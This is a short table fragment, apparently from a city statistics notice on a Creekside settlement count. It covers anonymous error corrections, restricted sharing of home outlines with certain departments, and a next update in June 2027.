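| Corrections | Anyone can report an error at the ward office, by phone or through the Creekside residents' committee, without giving a name or proof of title. The statistics office replies within 30 days and publishes every change. |
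| Restricted data | At the request of Creekside residents, the city does not publish the outlines of homes from the field count. The health and flood departments may use them. The land enforcement office may not. |
| Next update | June 2027. |
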